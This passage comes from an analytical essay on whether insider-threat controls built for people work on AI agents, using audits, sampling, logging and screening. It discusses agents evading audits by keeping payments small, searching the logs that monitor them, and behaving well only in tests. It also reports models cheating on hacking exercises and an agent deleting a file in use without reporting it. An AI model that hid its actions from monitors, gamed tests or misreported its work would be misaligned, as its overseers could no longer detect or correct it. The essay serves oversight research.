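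Other problems would survive the change:

- A single theft that the first model has finished and recorded plausibly needs no further attention.
- If the first model left a scheduled program running, the program could continue the concealment while the model was away.
- A model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may have done nothing yet.
- A substitute with the same flaw, perhaps because it came from the same developer, may make the same false adjustment. Another copy of the same model is hardly a substitute at all.

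The substitute's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. Agents often keep notes for later sessions, and the town might naturally give these to the substitute to help it start quickly. But if the first model had written that a certain account needed no reconciliation, the substitute might leave that account alone, much as Swanson requested only the accounts that Crundwell named. The town should first give the substitute the bank's records and the town's own written procedures. It should share the first model's notes only afterwards, when any disagreement with them would be informative.

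Disagreement between two models would be weak evidence of fraud, since honest models may classify the same purchase differently. A reviewer with 400 trivial differences to read may also miss the important one, so it would make sense to start with differences in who received money.

### Testing whether the division holds

Nobody counts the attempted frauds that failed, but the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) could collect some of the missing evidence. It could add separation of duties to its list of controls and report how often one person committed the fraud alone despite it. It could also ask investigators whether anyone had refused to help the perpetrator. Even a rough count of refusals would help show how much of the protection came from colleagues' reluctance, though it would leave out approaches that nobody reported.

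A developer could run the experiment directly on AI agents. It could build a copy of a town's payment system with fake money and instruct a capable agent to move $8,000 to a test account without anyone noticing, within several weeks of simulated time. The agent would have all four functions in some trials and only one in others. The second party would vary between a trained bookkeeper, a different model and another copy of the agent.

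The agent's methods would matter more than its success rate. If it mostly used forgotten logins, editable procedures or gaps between records, the town could fix the division of duties whoever the second party was. If it succeeded mainly by persuading the second party, and did so far more often with AI systems than with bookkeepers, the critics would be right that much of the protection had come from the bookkeeper.

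## What auditors can find from outside the work

Auditors work after the fact, so their value depends on whether the wrongdoer has to act again. An audit in June can still prevent a July theft by an employee who steals every month. But if an AI agent needs to act only once, the audit may discover the act too late to prevent anything.

If the structural case is right, audits should work about as well on AI agents as on people, because a bank statement shows the same payment whoever made it. Critics expect audits to work less well on AI agents, because auditors also rely on insiders who are willing to tell them what happened.

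### What makes an audit a check

An audit restrains people only if the auditor is independent of them, gets evidence from a source they do not control, and can report to someone who will act. Barings' internal auditors were independent enough of Nick Leeson to object to his double role in 1994, but the bank did not follow their advice.

Independence is hard to arrange because the company under audit usually pays the auditor. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act let companies keep paying their auditors but moved the hiring and supervision of auditors from managers to a committee of the board. It also barred auditors from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit.

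An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid matters a good deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in that group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

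### The missing bank balances at Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in trustee accounts in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved its books for years.

To check a bank balance, an auditor normally writes to the bank at an independently obtained address, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not done this between 2016 and 2018 with a Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of Wirecard's cash. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

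By 2020 the money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. That June, both banks said the documents showing Wirecard's balances were false. Within days Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency. EY, Wirecard's auditor, maintained that even a very thorough audit may not uncover a fraud in which many parties collude. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest.

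The end of the Wirecard case fits the structural argument well, because the banks' answer was enough to expose the fraud without anyone having to understand motives. But nobody pressed for that answer until people had come forward. Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, gave internal documents to the Financial Times, which reported allegations of forged contracts in January 2019. After further articles, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, for a special audit, and KPMG could not confirm that the cash existed. By EY's last audit, Wirecard was under much more suspicion than it had been during the earlier ones.

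An AI agent that prepares the auditor's file would be in the same position as the trustee and as Rita Crundwell, who satisfied the auditors of Dixon, Illinois, with invoices she had written herself.

### How many payments to read

Auditors rarely read everything, so they may miss a bad payment because it is not in their sample. If a share *f* of payments are bad and the auditor picks *n* payments at random, each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being good. The chance that all of them are good is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bad payment is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

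| Share of payments that are bad | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 3% | 26% |

An auditor who samples 300 payments is therefore very likely to catch a clerk who diverts one payment in 100, but very unlikely to catch one who diverts one in 10,000. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of payments. If there are exactly 10,000 payments and one is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share the auditor reads, so the auditor must read 9,500 payments to have a 95% chance.

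These figures are also optimistic because they assume that the auditor recognizes every bad payment. Suppose the auditor recognizes only one in five. With *f* at 1%, a sample of 300 then has about a 45% chance of exposing the fraud, about the same as a sample of 60 if the auditor recognized every bad payment. If the agent disguises the bad payments so well that nobody would recognize them, a larger sample doesn't help.

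Auditors also select payments that are large or unusual. This catches a careless thief more often than random sampling does. But an agent that knows the criteria can avoid selection by keeping its payments small and ordinary, so at least part of the sample should be random.

### Repeated theft and a single act

Suppose an agent diverts $8,000 at a time, and an auditor reads a random 3% of payments soon after they go out. If the auditor recognizes every theft in the sample, the agent will commit 33 thefts on average, counting the one that exposes it, and the town will lose about $267,000. If the auditor reads 30% of payments, the average falls to about three thefts and $27,000. Auditing roughly limits the losses from repeated theft, and auditing more payments lowers the limit.

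There is no such limit for an agent that acts once. Reading 30% of the records gives a 30% chance of finding the act, but by then the harm has already happened. If the agent has published a secret or sabotaged a power station, the auditor can mostly only explain what happened. An irreversible act needs a check beforehand, such as a second approval, a hard limit on permissions, or the staged release reviews that some AI companies now hold.

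Auditors have an advantage in catching one-off acts by AI agents that they lack with people, because a developer may supply the same model to many customers. An act that is rare in each place may then be common overall. Suppose 100 towns use the same bookkeeping agent, and it diverts one payment in 10,000 in each town. An auditor who reads 300 payments in one town has about a 3% chance of finding a theft. If an auditor in each of the 100 towns does the same, the chance that at least one finds a theft is about 95%. If the auditors share what they find, that discovery could protect every other customer. It comes too late if the first act is catastrophic or if all the copies act on the same day.

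### Who discovers fraud first

Outside auditors discover few of the frauds that come to light. In its 2024 survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported that tips exposed 43% of cases, internal audit 14% and external audit 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Most of the defrauded organizations had external audits, so a lack of audits doesn't explain the low figure.

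What external auditors find depends partly on what they look for. Their job is to judge whether the accounts are wrong by enough to matter to investors. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at about 5% of profit before tax, or $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. The typical fraud in the association's 2026 survey cost $104,000, so that company's auditors could miss a fraud of that size without doing anything wrong.

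Auditors do somewhat better with large frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, 7%. Regulators from other fields and journalists exposed many of the rest.

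Those figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. To estimate how many stay hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. All its clients had to find new auditors, and their accounts drew extra scrutiny. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) compared how often frauds then surfaced at these companies and at others, and concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The result reflects poorly on routine audits, but it also shows that fresh scrutiny can find frauds they miss. A town that replaces its AI bookkeeper with a different model for a month hopes to uncover hidden problems in the same way.

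The critics' point about tips is strong, because an office where AI agents do most of the work has fewer people who might notice something and report it. A developer could train agents to report each other, but the agents may share the same flaw. Some tips, though, come from outsiders, such as unpaid suppliers, who will complain whether a person or an AI agent diverted the money.

AI companies still have human employees, and some of them raise concerns. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had worried about the security of its models months before a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reportedly ignored them. An outside auditor who interviewed those employees might have learned more than one who read only the company's test results.

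### Auditing the controls themselves

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required a kind of audit closer to what AI companies would need. Since 2004, auditors of larger US public companies have had to judge whether the company's internal controls work, as well as whether its accounts are right. These controls include separation of duties. In principle, such an audit can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, so it could help even against an agent that acts only once.

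Research on these audits is mixed. Smaller companies are exempt, which allows a rough comparison. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that some failed to disclose and fix weak controls, and the resulting poor performance cost $719 million. By these estimates the audits would have been worth their price, although exempt companies differ from larger ones in many other ways.

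The results in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) are less encouraging. Among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had reported the weakness at the time. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they paid their auditor more for non-audit services, and more likely if the auditor had put in more effort.

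The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors in the United States, inspects a selection of audits every year. In 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the rate was 20%. The board deliberately inspects riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, and an opinion without enough evidence may still be correct. But these firms are experienced, know they may be inspected, and work in a profession with detailed standards and more than a century of practice, while auditors of AI systems have none of these advantages yet.

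### Complete logs and exact replay

Auditors of AI agents could have better evidence than any auditor of people, because a company can record everything an agent reads, every command it issues and every answer it gets back. If an auditor asks a bookkeeper about a payment from last March, the bookkeeper's recollection may be wrong or self-serving. With an AI agent, the auditor can use the records to see the invoice, the instructions and any working notes exactly as the agent had them.

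The auditor may also be able to run the decision again. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input, its settings and the random numbers used to choose among likely words. If the company has saved all of these, a rerun should in theory produce the same output. In practice it often doesn't, because servers group requests together, and the size of the group affects how the hardware rounds its sums. These tiny differences can change a word, and then everything after it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group no longer mattered, which made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model down.

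Replay can help an auditor in two ways:

1. It tests the record. If someone has altered a logged answer, the rerun will produce something else.
2. It tests the decision. The auditor can change the supplier's name, or delete a sentence in the invoice that asks for urgent payment, and see whether the agent still pays.

A human bookkeeper who redoes last March's invoices knows that an auditor is watching. In an exact replay, an AI agent receives the same input as before, so it can't tell that it is being audited. If the auditor changes the input, the agent may be able to tell, because a clumsy change can look like a test. Exact replay also can't show what the agent would do in situations it hasn't encountered.

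All of this requires a record that the agent cannot alter. A separate system has to write the log, as the Australian-led guidance on agents recommends. That system can also use hashes to make deletions detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and every hour the system sends the latest hash to the auditor. If someone removes an entry after that, either the chain will be broken or its hashes will no longer match the ones the auditor holds.

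This protects the entries in the log but can't reveal actions missing from it. Financial auditors face the same problem and work in both directions. They pick entries from the ledger and look for the money, which could have exposed Wirecard. They also check that payments on the bank statement appear in the ledger, which could have exposed Crundwell. An auditor of an AI agent should likewise start from the bank's records or the network traffic and check that every item has a matching log entry.

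With complete logs, software can read all 10,000 payments instead of a sample of 300, so sample size no longer limits the auditor. The auditor is still limited by the chance of recognizing a bad payment, which more records do not improve.

### The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would adopt internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

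The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. By then they must also announce how they will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

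The dates are awkward because an auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The job has also changed a little, since in September the auditor was to assess whether the controls worked, but in the December statement the auditor is to "monitor model safety." An auditor who monitors becomes one of the controls, and somebody else would then have to check whether the monitoring works.

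The accord resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley system in outline but lacks most of its rules:

| Question | Audits of large US public companies | The AI accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays the auditor? | The company, through a committee of its board | The company hires; no separate source of payment announced |
| Who may be an auditor? | A registered firm that meets legal tests of independence | Not defined |
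| What does the auditor measure against? | Public standards | The company's own minimum standards |
| Who gets the auditor's opinion? | Investors and the public | A committee of the company's board |
| Who inspects the auditor? | The PCAOB | Nobody named |
| What happens if the company doesn't comply? | Legal penalties | No enforcement mechanism announced |

Avani Desai's main complaint in *Schellman CEO* (2026) is the gap over who qualifies as an auditor. Her firm sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it business, but the argument is sound regardless of who makes it. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from within the trade, adds that rules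 would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Access matters at least as much, and the published milestones do not give auditors a right to see anything in particular. An auditor might get raw logs and a copy of the model to test, or only a slide deck. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, Duball reports. That difficulty is a reason to specify access in advance. If the companies choose which logs to hand over, their auditors will be in the same position as EY was with Wirecard's screenshots.

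Models also change faster than accounts do, so an annual audit could describe a system that is no longer in use. Desai mentions a new service from the main US accountants' association and the company AIUC that combines a conventional audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are an improvement, but an agent with new instructions can do a lot in the three months between them.

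The White House obtained similarly vague promises in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. Some of these called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) later examined how well companies had kept their promises, and recommended addressing underspecified commitments and making more information public.

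### Hiding bad actions for auditors to find

The new auditors could measure how much they can find. A company could let a busy agent work for a month in a copy of its systems and have a separate team hide 50 harmful actions among the ordinary ones and keep the list secret. Some of the harmful actions would recur every few days, and others would happen once.

Several groups of auditors would then look for them. The first would get the company's own summary, the second the complete logs, and the third the logs and the ability to replay decisions. The fourth would get all of this and could also interview employees who had worked with the agent. If the third group found nearly everything and the interviews added little, outside evidence would be enough, and the critics would be wrong that auditors need people who will talk. If the interviews made a large difference, companies that replace most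 of their staff with agents would lose a safeguard that better logs do not restore.

The auditors should also record how long each discovery took, because the time available to limit the damage varies. If a bank can reverse a diverted payment within ten days, finding it after nine is still useful, but finding a leaked password within minutes may be too late.

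## Whether screening and deterrence work on an AI insider

The military requires both people who guard a nuclear weapon to pass a screening program first, and both know that misusing the weapon could send them to prison. An AI agent has no debts or criminal record for an investigator to check, and nobody can jail it.

If the structural case is right, it should not matter much whether screening and deterrence work on an AI, because a second key also stops an unscreened person who doesn't fear punishment. Critics expect the check to lose much of its value without them, and arithmetic supports the critics on screening. Suppose one soldier in 100 would help to misuse a weapon. If commanders paired soldiers at random, both would be willing in one pair out of 10,000. If screening first removed nine out of ten willing soldiers, both would be willing in only about one pair in a million. Making willing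 soldiers ten times rarer thus makes willing pairs a hundred times rarer, as long as screening's mistakes about the two people are independent. How much an organization loses without screening depends on how well screening works.

### Removals from nuclear duty

In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, Abrams (1986) describes how the Personnel Reliability Program screened people for work with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Candidates went through a background investigation, a security clearance, a review of their medical and personnel files, and an interview about their attitude to the job. A doctor could approve a candidate from the files alone. After the initial screening, there was no regular formal review. Members had to report their own problems and their colleagues', and supervisors were supposed to monitor everyone.

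Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the number of people whom commanders removed each year. These are some of the figures:

| Year | People in the program | People removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

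Drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals over the whole period. Another 20% were for mental, physical or character traits, 16% for court-martials and other signs of contempt for the law, 15% for a poor attitude, 11% for alcohol abuse and 8% for negligence. The program shrank because the military had fewer weapons, stored them at fewer sites and used more automated surveillance. Abrams attributes the fall in the removal rate mainly to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981.

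A removal rate shows that some people who passed the first screening were unreliable, and that commanders acted on some of the problems they found. It doesn't show how many unreliable people stayed. Commanders will remove 3% of the force if 4% is unreliable and they find three quarters of those people, or if 30% is unreliable and they find a tenth. Abrams inferred from the 1990 figure that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the force at any one time, but that was the number removed over a year, and some of them just had a poor attitude. The number who remained could have been much lower or higher.

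The rate also depends on what counts as a reason for removal. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that the program covered only 10,603 people at the end of 2016, while another 36,464 Air Force guards were under separate standards. Earlier that year, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards it had removed or rejected, and 2,628 regained their eligibility. Some of the problems may have gone away, such as a medical condition that had healed. Others no longer counted as reasons for removal, such as doing the job badly after hypnosis.

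The US Energy Department ran a similar program for people with access to nuclear material. According to ORISE's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), generally fewer than 5% of the program's removals in any year between 1992 and 2000 involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most people left because they had retired, their paperwork was late or their job had changed, so the total number of removals would greatly overstate the number of dangerous insiders.

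Screening for alcohol and drug use may also do little to find a spy. John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968, belonged to the Personnel Reliability Program. Abrams knew of no independent evaluation of how well the program worked.

### A year at Bangor

Bangor, a submarine base in Washington State, had about 5,000 servicemen and 1,700 nuclear weapons. The program had certified 1,024 of the men. Abrams describes four cases connected with the base between January 1989 and January 1990:

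- An 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower. In the preceding weeks he had talked about suicide, pushed a needle and thread into his arms, and said that in an earlier life he had died fighting in Vietnam.
- A technician who belonged to the launch team on a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple after answering their advertisement.
- Police arrested a commander who had once led a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed a man and a woman to death.
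- Another submarine technician shot two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk dead and then killed himself, according to the official account, which a lawyer for his family disputed.

All four men had been through the program, and recent reviews had found no reason to remove any of them. These cases show that the program could certify someone who was close to killing people. They don't show a two-person rule failing, because none of the violence involved a nuclear weapon. Bangor drew attention because its cases came so close together, so such cases were probably rarer than its record suggests.

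At least two of the cases had warning signs. The Navy later learned that the technician who shot his crewmates drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and said he was a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Abrams had already suggested that friendship and peer pressure might keep people from reporting one another.

Loyalties like these don't affect an AI agent's activity log, which software can search for signs of trouble. But the Marine's colleagues could have recognized that something was wrong because they knew how people normally behave. Nobody knows yet what warning sign in an AI agent would be equivalent to the needle and thread.

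### Ten bad assumptions

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes by intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and other organizations so that people who guard nuclear material can learn from them. Each of its ten lessons is about something managers should not assume.

| What managers assume | A counterexample |
|---|---|
| Dangerous insiders work for other organizations | The brother of Afghanistan's president died in 2011 at the hands of a guard who had worked for the family for seven years |
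| Background checks solve the problem | Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests |
| Someone will act on warning signs | An army psychiatrist defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before killing 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas |
| Insiders don't conspire | Conspiracies made up about 10% of the insider crimes in one database |
| One good safeguard is enough | Testers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tried, in about five minutes each on average |
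| Culture and morale don't matter | A Russian nuclear institute switched off its better radiation detector every Thursday, and the staff knew |
| Insiders don't know how to get around the safeguards | Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, searched its records for his own name |
| Staff follow the security rules | Managers at Y-12, a US nuclear site, told guards in advance where a mock attack would come |
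| Only malicious insiders matter | A director of the CIA handled secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention is enough | Operators of the Fukushima nuclear plant thought a severe accident almost unthinkable and prepared little for one |

Organizations that consider their staff an elite have the most faith in their loyalty. Diamond mines and casinos expect some employees to steal, but intelligence agencies and nuclear sites often praise their employees' loyalty so much that managers come to rely on it. An AI company that advertises its model's good character could easily make the same mistake.

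Background checks also go out of date because people change. In Stanford News Service's *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan says they are "like snapshots, not portraits." Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. The checks don't protect against coercion either, such as the threats to the keyholders' families in the Northern Bank robbery.

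Screening suits an AI model better than a person in one respect, because the model's weights stay the same until someone changes them. However, an agent built on the model may acquire new instructions, new tools and months of its own notes.

The guide cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Before the attack, 97% of them had worried supervisors or coworkers, and 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a demotion or dismissal. Because the study covered only insiders who committed sabotage, these figures don't establish that watching for troubled employees would prevent nearly all of it.

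However, the 97% is the share of saboteurs who worried someone, while a manager needs to know what share of the employees who worry someone are saboteurs. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom ten will commit sabotage. Colleagues worry about all ten, and also about one in ten of the others. The manager then has a list of 1,009 people, about 99% of them harmless. Investigators also looked for warning signs after the attacks, when odd behavior is easier to find and remember. Reporting worries is still worthwhile, but the manager has no obvious way to shorten the list.

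The setbacks are probably not a useful warning sign for AI agents, since there is little reason to think that an agent behaves worse after a demotion. Past misbehavior is more informative, but only if somebody passes on the record. The army kept its detailed notes on the Fort Hood psychiatrist only at his local base, and it destroyed such notes whenever an officer moved. The evaluations that moved with him were all positive. A company that catches an AI agent falsifying accounts may likewise keep quiet, so the agent's next customer won't know about it.

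Bunn and Sagan wanted countries to share analyses of security incidents, as nuclear operators already did with accidents. The AI evaluator METR has started something similar for AI agents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and engaged in some deception. The list includes only cases that people noticed and reported, so it can't show how common such incidents are.

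### Hanssen, Snowden and the second administrator

Robert Hanssen sold secrets to Moscow while working in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that looks for spies. The job let him check whether he was a suspect. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the bureau's database for his own name, changed how he contacted the Russians when he thought investigators were getting close, and avoided jobs that would have required a lie detector test. An official report listed "lack of deterrence" among the reasons he became a spy, along with money, low self-esteem and a fascination with espionage. He was convinced he could get away with spying, and he avoided being caught for about two decades.

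An AI agent could be in a similar position if it can search the logs or emails in which people discuss its behavior. A company can prevent this by separating duties, so the agent has no access to the system that monitors it. It is harder to stop a model from learning during training how companies generally monitor agents, because much of that information is public.

Edward Snowden worked as a contract system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. In 2013 he copied a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists. The agency had already vetted him for a security clearance. As an administrator, he had unusually broad access to its computers and could copy files without a colleague present.

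The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded by announcing a two-person rule for system administrators who handled especially sensitive data. This supports the structural case, because the rule would stop any administrator from copying such data alone, so the agency didn't need to work out who might be the next Snowden. But the rule was harder to enforce than to announce. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not consistently locked its server racks and machine rooms. Both people in each pair also still had security clearances, so the rule didn't test what a second party can do without screening.

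Alexander also planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90%, mostly through automation. That removes human insiders, but the software that replaces them needs much of the same access. If the software is an AI agent, the agency still has to watch it as it would a human administrator.

### Gain, detection and penalty

Economists usually describe deterrence as a comparison between what an insider expects to gain, *G*, and the expected penalty, *d* × *F*. Here *d* is the insider's own estimate of the chance of detection, and *F* is how bad the penalty would be for the insider. The insider is deterred if *d* × *F* is greater than *G*. Suppose a town's treasurer could steal $8,000, and would consider losing the job and going to prison as bad as losing $400,000. Believing that the chance of detection is above 2% should then deter the treasurer.

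Hanssen thought *d* was close to zero. Snowden's *G* came from his belief that the public ought to know what was in the documents, not from money, and he accepted exile as a consequence. Threats are a weak deterrent to someone who, like Snowden, thinks the act is right.

Still, deterrence often works on people. In 1980, 27% of US military personnel said in a survey that they had used drugs in the past 30 days. By 1985, after the military introduced widespread urine tests and zero tolerance, the figure was about 14%. Abrams thinks the policy almost certainly caused the drop. The military had no comparable policy for alcohol, which was legal. Average drinking fell by about a third during the 1980s, but the rate of dependence hardly changed.

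People also behave well for reasons other than fear. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents and recommends separation of duties, close monitoring of users with special privileges, and "positive incentives." It reports less insider misbehavior where employees feel that their organization supports them. The equivalent for an AI agent is unclear.

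Deterrence can work only on a system that in some sense weighs gains against penalties. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details because of text planted in an invoice may not be pursuing any gain, in which case the threat of a penalty would not deter it. For a system that training has pushed toward high scores, the score is something like a gain.

**Detection.** A company can make *d* much higher for an AI agent than for a person, because software can record and read everything the agent does. But *d* is the insider's estimate, so the agent must have information about the monitoring and act on it. If the agent can't distinguish tests from real work, any opportunity to cheat might be a test, which should help deter it. If it can, it may behave well in tests, where *d* is high, and badly in real work, where *d* is lower.

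**Penalty.** A developer can withdraw, delete or retrain a model. Whether this amounts to a penalty depends on how far ahead the model's goals extend. Withdrawal penalizes a model with a lasting goal, because the model can no longer pursue it, but withdrawal next week doesn't matter to a model whose only goal is a high score on its present task. A model with lasting goals is also more dangerous, however, and it has the reason to resist shutdown that Kolt warned about.

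Even for such a system, *F* may be small. A 40-year-old treasurer who gets caught could lose 25 years of salary, whereas a model that its developer intends to replace in six months could lose at most six months of work. If a single act would achieve the model's goal, losing those months may not matter to it.

Unlike punishment of a person, withdrawal can apply to every copy of a model at once. If 300 copies each misbehave once, with a 1% chance of detection each time, the chance of catching at least one is 95%. A system whose goals depend on all its copies remaining in use therefore faces much worse odds than a single dishonest clerk, but the fate of the other copies makes no difference to one concerned only with its own task.

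Retraining is closer to correction than to punishment, because it can change a model's behavior without relying on fear. But trainers can only correct misconduct they notice. If they miss the best-hidden cases, training may teach the model to hide its misconduct better.

### Threatening 22 models with failure

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how AI models respond to threats. It describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Each exercise had a hidden string of text, called a flag, which a model could find by breaking into the target system. Models could also cheat by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the files that ran the test.

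With ordinary instructions, all but one of the models cheated, and 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. Dreadnode then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately, and a harsher prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but even under the harshest prompt, eight models passed some exercises by cheating. Four models cheated more in response to a warning, and cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure.

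This looks like partial deterrence, and the shift in methods resembles burglars moving to a street without cameras. But the harshest prompt also made the rules clearer, so a model that had treated a web search as acceptable could have stopped because of the explicit instruction rather than the penalty. Automatic failure is also a penalty within the task, so it might matter even to a system with no concern for the future. The experiment doesn't show whether threatening to withdraw or retrain a model would deter it.

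### One model, thousands of tests

Better screening may partly make up for the deterrence that developers lose. A developer can put a model through hundreds of staged temptations, reset it after each one, and then deploy an exact copy, which an employer can't do with a job applicant.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published the results of one such test. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company repeated each variant of a scenario five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

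| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

No personnel office has figures like these for job applicants. A town choosing an AI bookkeeper would have good reason to avoid the last two models, even without knowing why they cheat. But a low rate can still mean a lot of cheating when an agent does a lot of work. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of 10,000 invoices a month, it would cheat on 80. The real number could be much lower, because most invoices offer less incentive to cheat than a test scenario does.

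More tests can rule out lower rates of cheating. If a model completes 3,000 independent tests without cheating, the town can be 95% confident that the model cheats less than about once in 1,000 times under the same conditions. That limit may not hold in real work, which may differ from the tests in ways that affect how the model behaves.

Tests have misled people's employers too. The guards at Y-12 earned "outstanding" ratings, and their company earned bonuses, for exercises the guards knew about up to three weeks in advance. In 2014 the Air Force found that nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reports that the Air Force suspended almost half the base's launch officers from nuclear duty. It suspected about 40 of them of cheating, and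 most of the others had probably known and said nothing. Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* quotes their general as saying that none of them had needed the answers to pass, but that they "felt compelled to cheat to get a perfect score." This closely resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score at the expense of the task.

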